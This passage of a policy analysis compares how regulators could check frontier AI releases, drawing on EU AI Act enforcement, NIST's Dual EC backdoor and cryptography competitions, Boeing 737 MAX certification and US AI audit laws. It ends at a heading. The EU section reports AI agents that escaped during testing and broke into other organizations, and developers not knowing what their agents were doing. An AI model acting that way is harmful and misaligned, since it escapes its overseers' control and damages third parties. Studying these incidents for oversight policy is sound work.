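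In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. According to the law firm CMS, the measures reduced the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because broad agreement is the main reason to use such a committee, and a small group of specialists could have written the drafts without one.

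EU legislators eventually moved the deadlines for companies instead. An amending law postponed most high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Delaying the rules for hiring software does some harm to job applicants, but a similar delay would do more damage to a frontier standard. In the about 16 months from August 2025 to the end of 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow more than tenfold at the UK institute's doubling time of 4.7 months. Every new model could therefore exceed a committee's carefully chosen threshold by the time the committee finished it.

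Consensus drafting could still suit the parts of a release standard that change less from one generation of models to the next, such as terminology, record formats and the calculation of confidence intervals. A broad committee would give these parts wide acceptance, but test tasks and thresholds need a body that can revise them within months.

### Who can judge whether a developer complies?

In May 2024 the Commission promised that the AI Office would have more than 140 employees (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024), and two years later it did. But the office also promotes innovation and has well over 100 responsibilities, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many people there can assess a frontier model.

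Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave a better figure in a reply to the European Parliament, quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office's AI safety unit had over 40 employees, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 21 technical staff. The UK institute, which had no law to enforce, reported about 90 in August 2025. A background in cybersecurity also may not include experience with frontier AI.

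Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) explains why the office grew slowly. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with tax advantages, while leading AI companies paid some technical employees more than $1 million. Hiring took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faced political pressure to balance nationalities. It did attract people from Google, Oxford and the UK institute, but at least two employees moved to the UK institute in the same year.

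Important posts, including that of lead scientific adviser, stayed empty while the rules were being written. Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024. The following May, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had received dozens of applications but appointed nobody. By the time enforcement began in August 2026, it had chosen Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The search therefore took up to 20 months after applications closed, more than twice as long as writing the Code.

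The AI Office wants to add about 40 people in 2027 to help enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists posts for specialists in evaluating models, attacking their safeguards and securing their weights. But some of the posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the Commission had not secured the budget when it advertised them. Recruits start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Six years is long enough to learn the work and train a successor, but a one-year first contract may put off candidates with secure jobs.

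Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. Even if all 40 new recruits joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80.

The Commission has therefore bought in expertise. It offered €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety, split into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots each cover one type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. According to the European Commission's tender notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractors are to work out with the AI Office how each harm could happen, propose "corresponding thresholds," and build test tools that only the Commission can see.

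These contracts could fill the largest gap in the Code by giving the Commission its own risk thresholds. If the Commission has a threshold for a biological risk, it can ask a developer why the developer's own tier is higher. But the Commission would still have to decide whether a contractor's threshold was sensible, and the Code does not require developers to adopt it.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, won the part of the tender covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes plans for threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The consortium includes SecureBio, which also won a contract for biological tests from CAISI, as SecureBio (2026) notes. Both organizations are based in the United States, so the Commission could use the tender to draw on people it could not have hired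 as staff. Using the same supplier as CAISI may make American and European results easier to compare, but an error in SecureBio's approach could then mislead both governments.

A third source of help is the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. Most are academics, according to the Commission. Bengio is a member, so at least one of the Code's authors can advise on how to interpret it. The panel can tell the AI Office that a developer's argument is weak, but its members work part-time and are unlikely to spend weeks reading the records of test attempts.

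etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission was also building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models. The Commission had evidently concluded that it could not rely only on what developers told it.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how developers must give access for the Commission's tests and how the Commission selects outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

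The first formal requests for information followed before the end of the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he may have seen the requests arrive. One set, sent to leading developers, covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

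On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to the summer's incidents, which included the Hugging Face attack and break-ins by Anthropic's models at three other organizations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026).

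The office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reasons Virkkunen gave reporters in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission did not know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

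Her last remark points to a weakness in any reporting rule, which is that a developer can report only what it has noticed. An agency that wants a complete count also needs to know whether the developer's monitoring would catch an escaped agent. The AI Office would have to make this further technical judgment about how the company works from records the company supplies.

The incidents also raised a legal question about when the Act begins to apply. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers models in testing until they go on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

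Under the official's reading, a developer with careless test procedures breaks the law only if the carelessness leads to an escape. The safety chapter is broader on paper, because the framework should cover models still in development. But a company can leave the voluntary Code and then argue that the Act's exemption protects it. A release standard that applies from the first risky test, rather than from the sale of the product, would avoid this dispute.

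The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The hardest part of the Code remains untested, because the Commission has not publicly ruled on whether any developer's risk tiers were adequate.

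### Too heavy for companies, or too easy?

Developers had split over the Code by the time enforcement began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most leading developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

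The complaint about uncertainty is partly justified. A company that defines its own tiers cannot know whether the Commission will accept them until it has invested in a model, and a term like "state of the art" could mean something stricter by the time officials read the company's report. The complaint about burden is stronger for smaller companies than for Meta, which can afford a safety team. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made a similar complaint about the high-risk rules, saying companies should not have to follow them while the guidance and standards were still missing.

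Campaign groups made the opposite complaint while the Code was in draft. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, argued that AI companies had better access to the chairs than other participants and used it to weaken the text. The chairs wrote that the third draft concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code. Simplification that reduces paperwork for companies might look to critics like the removal of safeguards.

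The final chapter leaves the most important numbers to the companies, which is consistent with the critics' account. But the chairs also had a good scientific reason for this, since specialists could not defend a precise threshold for biological weapons and the right token budget kept changing. Giving the companies access also had a legitimate purpose, because they knew the most about how frontier tests work. Better evidence of dilution would be a specific requirement that independent experts supported and companies opposed in their comments, and that disappeared from the next draft. The companies' willingness to sign proves little either way, because they may have found the Code easy to follow or preferred a known text to arguing with the Commission about another way to comply.

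Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organizations sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its new powers firmly and arguing that the system's credibility depended on penalties. SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, also belongs to the FAR.AI consortium that supplies tests to the AI Office. A company facing a fine could use the letter to question SaferAI's neutrality as an evaluator, even if its tests are sound. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The six-month mark falls at the beginning of February 2027, shortly after the Commission is due to decide whether to open its first formal cases.

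## Cryptography at NIST: relying on another agency, then on open competition

NIST, which houses CAISI, has written encryption standards since the 1970s with a small staff of cryptographers, and it has used outside expertise in two ways. It relied on the NSA for a random-number generator that it standardized in 2006, and the NSA very probably planted a weakness in it. For two of its most important encryption standards, NIST asked cryptographers around the world to submit designs and attack one another's. NIST writes these standards for civilian federal systems, but companies in many countries build them into their products, so a flaw can spread widely.

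### Two constants and a secret number

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and computers make those keys from random numbers. A *pseudorandom number generator* turns a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence of numbers. It keeps an internal number, called its *state*, and calculates each output from it. Anyone who learns the state can predict the later outputs and any keys made from them.

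Dual EC DRBG is a generator of this kind. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. On such a curve, one can multiply a point by a whole number to get another point. The multiplication is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the multiplier. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the basic calculation, which has two steps:

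1. The generator multiplies Q by its state, s, and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the resulting point, sQ.
2. It multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next state.

Suppose whoever chose the constants first picked a secret number, d, and then made P equal to dQ. An attacker who knows d and sees an output can reconstruct sQ and multiply it by d to get sP, which gives the next state. If d were 3 and the state were 5, the attacker would reconstruct 5Q from the output and multiply it by 3 to get 15Q, which is the same point as 5P because P is 3Q. A real d would have more than 70 digits, so nobody else could guess it.

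The generator drops 16 bits of each 256-bit output, which leaves an attacker at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Dropping 128 bits would have closed the back door, because the attacker would have faced 2¹²⁸ possibilities, too many for any computer.

Bernstein and colleagues helped test the attack on real software. The secret number d for the published constants is not publicly known, so the researchers substituted constants whose d they knew. On a cluster of 16 processors, they broke a connection protected by one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in under three seconds. Another version took about an hour. The experiment showed what someone who knew d could do, but it did not show that the NSA knew it.

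### How the generator entered the standard

Dual EC reached NIST through X9, a US committee that writes standards for the financial industry. The NSA contributed the generator, while NIST's staff concentrated on other designs they understood better. In notes on a draft, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey called the section on elliptic curves "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone, possibly from the NSA, to check it.

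In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. A private key of that kind would open the back door. Johnson added that there was a more open way to generate Q, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he could not discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood the significance of this answer at the time.

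The first of two clearer warnings came in 2005, when Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, told X9 about the possible back door. The NSA responded that it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for federal certification. NIST added instructions for generating other constants, but it recommended against using other constants and certified only products with the originals.

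In early 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's outputs were biased. The obvious fix was to output fewer bits, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA maintained that no fix was necessary, and NIST published the standard that June without correcting the bias.

### From public warning to withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*. They pointed out that the standard did not state how Q was derived. They also noted that a number linking the two constants had to exist, but did not show that anyone knew it. That November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the problem to a wider audience. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the number, and kept the generator.

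Many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that, but NIST's records showed that dozens of certified products included it, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE. In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. The leaked documents also described a wider program to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE.

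Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said he had wanted the generator in the standard so that the NSA could use it, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and told NIST that others could pick their own constants. But this does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate Q, or why it would pay a company to use the generator.

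NIST advised against using Dual EC five days after the 2013 reports. In April 2014 it announced that it had removed the generator from a draft revision, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. The final revision appeared on 24 June 2015, according to the website *Dual EC DRBG*, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

### What the 2014 committee concluded

NIST's main outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, asked seven experts to find out what had gone wrong. The board reported the findings in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

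Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, reported that nobody at NIST was an expert in elliptic curves when it adopted the standard, and that the staff had too many other projects. Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer, counted "just a handful of cryptographers" at the agency. He recommended at least two for each standard and suggested about 40 as an initial goal. Steve Lipner of Microsoft supported bringing in visiting experts from industry and universities, but only to supplement a strong permanent staff.

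A shortage of expertise explains only part of the failure. NIST knew about the possible back door a year before it published the standard, and the researchers who found the bias had put their results in writing. Even someone with no expertise in elliptic curves could see that a random-number generator should not produce biased numbers. But a specialist would probably have understood Johnson's answer in 2004 and might have objected before people could argue for keeping the generator because devices already used it.

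NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked whether there *was* a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that *could* have one. The second question is much easier for an agency with less expertise than its adviser, because officials do not have to prove bad intent. NIST could have settled it by choosing new constants through a public procedure.

Several of the experts still wanted NIST to consult the NSA, which has often improved NIST's standards. In the 1970s the NSA made unexplained changes to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academics took years to work out that these protected it against an attack they had not known about at the time. But the NSA also advocated shortening the key to 56 bits, which made DES easier to break by trying every key.

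### The new written process

NIST (2015) promised several changes in response:

- It would publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it.
- It would manage each standard in seven steps, from identifying the need to withdrawing the standard, and involve the public throughout.
- People could appeal if NIST had not followed its procedures, but not against the technical content.
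- An extra $6 million would go to cryptography and related work, including new staff and outside research.

The final version appeared in March 2016 and contains nine principles, including transparency and global acceptability, according to FedScoop's *NIST ups transparency in new crypto standards*. According to AFCEA, an association for defense and security professionals, NIST acknowledges in the document that its mission may conflict with those of law enforcement and national-security agencies, and affirms that it makes its own decisions. NIST also promised to review the document at least every five years, but its publication record lists no later edition.

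These rules would have made the Dual EC decision harder to hide. An outsider could have read the NSA's request to keep the original constants and asked why. But officials could have published that request and still deferred to it, so the additional staff matter as much as the rules.

### Two open competitions

NIST already knew a better way to borrow expertise when it accepted Dual EC. In January 1997 it had announced that it was seeking a replacement for DES, to be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Anyone could submit a cipher, a method of scrambling data with a key, if they published the full design. Other cryptographers then tried to break the submitted ciphers, and rival entrants had a particular incentive to succeed. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rivest called AES "perhaps the jewel" of NIST's cryptographic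 standards.

The second competition was for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is encryption and digital signatures that should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Such computers could break the public-key methods that now protect most internet connections. NIST called for submissions in December 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

| | AES | Post-quantum cryptography |
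|---|---|---|
| Time from announcement or call to standard | 4 years 10 months | 7 years 8 months |
| Entries accepted | 15 | 69, out of 82 submitted |
| Rounds | 2 | 3 before the first selections, then a fourth for further candidates |
| Candidates left in later rounds | 5 | 26, then 15 |
| Designs selected | 1 | 4 in July 2022, of which 3 became standards in 2024 |

In July 2022 NIST advanced one post-quantum candidate, SIKE, to the fourth round of its competition for further study. SIKE's security relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden path between elliptic curves. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that drew on a theorem from 1997 and recovered the key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

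The competition worked in that outsiders broke SIKE before it became a standard. But cryptographers had been able to study the design since 2017, and the theorem used to break it was much older, so years without a successful attack had been weaker evidence of security than they seemed. Rivest had warned in 2014 that any algorithm might fail suddenly, and had recommended standardizing backups based on different assumptions. NIST's first post-quantum standards include two signature methods based on different kinds of mathematics.

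### What NIST's own staff had to do

Outsiders submitted the designs and found most of the attacks on them, but NIST had to set the requirements. Its staff specified how much computing effort an attack should take, which kinds of attack counted, and how to compare speed and memory use. If the staff had set the security target too low, a weak design could have met every requirement.

They also had to weigh conflicting results. Bart Preneel, another of the seven experts, explained that no single number can measure an algorithm's security, because attacks differ in the computing time, memory and data they need. Mathematical proofs help, but each applies only under certain assumptions, and some contain errors. In 2012, for example, researchers found mistakes in the original security proof for GCM, an encryption method that NIST had standardized. NIST had chosen GCM partly because patents covered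 more efficient alternatives.

In its 2015 response, NIST described competitions as lengthy and resource-intensive. They also take up outside researchers' time. Preneel thought NIST had issued more cryptographic documents than researchers could review, and that some had probably received too little scrutiny. The competitions avoided this problem because they were important enough to attract researchers' attention. An agency that ran a competition for every clause of a standard would soon lose its volunteers.

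### How far does AI resemble cryptography?

A cryptographer can publish an entire cipher because its security should depend only on the key. Anyone with a computer can then attack it, and anyone else can check whether the attack works. Outsiders can rarely test a frontier model this freely, because its developer controls their access and long tests cost far more than running one processor core for an hour.

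Speed is a more serious obstacle. The AES competition took 58 months and produced a standard that has remained in use for 25 years. But if the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the UK institute's figure, it would grow about 5,000-fold over 58 months, and about 2.4-fold even during a six-month competition.

Publishing flaws can also be more dangerous for AI models than for proposed cryptographic standards. Breaking SIKE in public did little harm because it was still a candidate, but a published method for getting a model to design a biological weapon could help an attacker immediately.

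An open competition could still produce *test methods*. An agency could give entrants an open-weight model, a set of harmless tasks and a fixed token budget, and ask them to build the harness that gets the best performance. The results would be easy to compare and could expose problems like the memory settings in the ARC-AGI-3 tests.

The agency could then publish the winning harness and run it on secret tasks, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm and keep the key secret. Its own staff would still have to write the secret tasks, check that high scores did not come from cheating, and repeat the competition as models changed. Biological tests would need a different arrangement, such as review by specialists with security clearance.

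A competition could not choose the risk threshold for frontier AI models. Castryck and Decru could demonstrate that SIKE was broken, but no similar demonstration could establish how much risk the public should accept. Researchers could show only that a threshold rests on a faulty test or a bad estimate of harm.

### What a release standard can borrow

Dual EC most clearly shows the risk of accepting unexplained numbers in a standard. Suppose a developer proposes that an agency restrict any model that completes more than 40% of its simulated attacks, and the developer's next model scores 38%. The 40% threshold may be reasonable, but officials should not have to guess why the developer chose it. They could ask for the data behind it, have another group derive a threshold independently, and publish as much of the reasoning as security allows.

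The same caution applies to the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409, because an agency that also gathers intelligence may have reasons it cannot disclose for wanting a model restricted or available. Having experts with security clearances from outside the NSA repeat some of its tests could help guard against this and also catch ordinary mistakes.

The Dual EC case is also a reason to have a fast way to suspend part of a standard. NIST took 21 months to remove the generator after advising against it, and several new generations of models could appear in that time. A release standard could let the agency suspend a test on the day someone shows that it is faulty and replace it with a second test that different people have already built.

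## Delegating the checks to companies and auditors

NIST used cryptographic designs from outsiders, but its own staff decided which ones met the requirements. Governments sometimes delegate this checking too, either to the company that makes the product or to an auditor the company hires. Aviation regulators have done this for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of this approach.

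### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both carried flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle seemed too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

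The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf while Boeing paid them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that turnover had left two relatively inexperienced FAA engineers overseeing the early work on MCAS, and that the agency later handed approval of the system to Boeing.

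The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Information about the software had reached separate groups in fragments, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. The panel did not object to delegation in itself.

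The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the surface by 2.5 degrees at a time, but did not update all the certification documents. The panel thought that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special review, because MCAS used the tail surface in a new way.

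*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a company pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result the pilot judged catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. Several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

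More expertise might not have been enough. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

A regulator that delegates has to decide which checks to keep for itself early on, when it knows least about the product. The FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS to decide how closely to review the system. An AI agency could make the same mistake if a developer described a change in how its model manages memory as a minor product update. An official who had only read test reports might approve the change without a new evaluation. An official who had tested models would ask for one, because two memory management settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

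### What Congress changed, and the case for delegation

Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers inside the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. Managers who interfere with the delegated employees face penalties.

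The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees. Managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

Defenders of delegation can point to a very good safety record. In the decade before regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, accidents on US passenger airlines killed one passenger. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the Senate that month that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. An advisory committee to the transportation secretary reviewed the system in 2020 and supported keeping it.

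This record shows that delegation can coexist with a high level of safety. It is unclear how much delegation contributed, because more reliable engines, better training and systems that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft made accidents rarer. The FAA's delegates also worked from detailed design rules that the agency had revised after decades of crash investigations, while AI auditors have no comparable rules.

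### Five texts on AI audits

The American laws and proposals of 2026 would mostly assign the checking to outside auditors, so a developer's own employees would not have to act for the government. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first of these laws, SB 315, on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going a significant step beyond the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit every year. California's governor signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Great American AI Act, which two House members released as a draft in June, would create federal licenses for auditors.

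| Text | Who sets the criteria | Who picks and pays the auditor | What access the auditor gets | Who can judge the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer writes its safety framework; the auditor follows "generally accepted" auditing standards | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No body named for the task |
| California SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for auditors, who propose their own methods | The developer, if it wants an audit | Not specified | The state agency, which can end an auditor's designation |
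| California AB 1405 | Industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Not specified; the client may pay | Not specified, but the auditor must report gaps | The state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
| White House Accord | The companies | Each company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federal law, with CAISI licensing the auditors | The developer | Reportedly full access | CAISI's director |

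### Illinois: auditing a company against its own framework

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework defining its thresholds for catastrophic risk. It must also hire an auditor each year to check whether it has complied with this part of the act, including whether it has followed its own framework.

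The developer chooses its own limits, as under the EU's code of practice. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether those limits are sensible, so a clean report does not prove that the model is safe.

The rules on money are stricter. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but the developer can still hire a different firm the following year. The auditor must also have experience "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A firm with no such people on staff could apparently qualify by having hired a few as contractors.

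The act entitles the auditor to materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but does not expressly let the auditor run its own tests on a model. For security reasons, the developer may make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for model weights or a recipe for a pathogen, but they would make it harder for the auditor to reanalyze thousands of test records.

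Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report, the act again gives it to them "with redactions." Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public-records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some, although the act does not explain how. If officials see only the redacted copy, the developer controls part of what the regulator learns, as Boeing did. The developer must at least justify each redaction.

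Annual audits are also too infrequent to serve as a check before release. Illinois requires developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments when they release a model, but the auditor may not look at them until months later.

### California: registering and designating auditors

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for safety. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, omits the commission. It instead gives the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's central administration, until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations."

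Applicants for this status propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicants have enough technical expertise, can manage conflicts of interest and are free from the developer's control. An auditor that learned of a fault in its harness could fix it without waiting for the state to amend a regulation. But the agency has to evaluate the methods in each application, which is hard for officials who have never run a test. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could help, although the engineers' employers would be the auditors' future clients.

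Developers don't have to use these organizations. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. A developer's main incentive to take part is legal. If it is sued over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive.

AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not review its own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job with the client in the previous 12 months.

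An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply for a job with the client soon afterward.

AB 1405's best provision for a release standard requires each report to list material gaps in the auditor's evidence and access. If a developer let its auditor read only 10 of 93 attempts at a simulated attack, the report would have to mention it. However, the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

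The Government Operations Agency may investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the law's independence standards, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. Accounting firms know a great deal about evidence and conflicts of interest, but the board has no particular reason to employ someone who can judge the quality of AI model tests.

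The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The higher figure equals CAISI's annual appropriation.

### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team make sure the monitoring works, and has an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess the same controls. A board committee at each company receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes most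 of the accord, and the quoted text does not mention publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to the government.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. This could bring expertise to the task, because the companies employ most of the people who have it. It also means that the companies write the standard, are audited against it and hire the auditors. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

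The committee of directors is a serious check because directors can dismiss executives and can face lawsuits if they ignore warnings. But a director who has never tested a model has as much difficulty judging the tests as an inexperienced official does, and hears about them mainly from people the company pays.

### Federal licenses under the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license and oversee the independent verification organizations. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, would have to retain one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these organizations would audit the developers' compliance with the bill's transparency rules. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for software buyers, describes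 audits twice a year with full access to records, staff and systems.

This draft is the only one of the five texts that would have an agency experienced with frontier models judge the auditors. CAISI's testers could ask an applicant to evaluate a model they had already tested, then compare the applicant's results with their own. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST. Unless Congress also provided the extra money proposed in the draft, the same few dozen people would have to both test models and license auditors.

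Political pressure could also affect decisions about an auditor's license. A director who feared being removed as abruptly as Collin Burns might hesitate to suspend an auditor that a powerful company liked. An audit also would not determine whether a model is released. Transformer points out that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

As of July 2026, the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress, mainly because Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. Its sponsors have tried to advance parts of it separately. Crowell & Moring also list the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation, among the bills Congress is considering.

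### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

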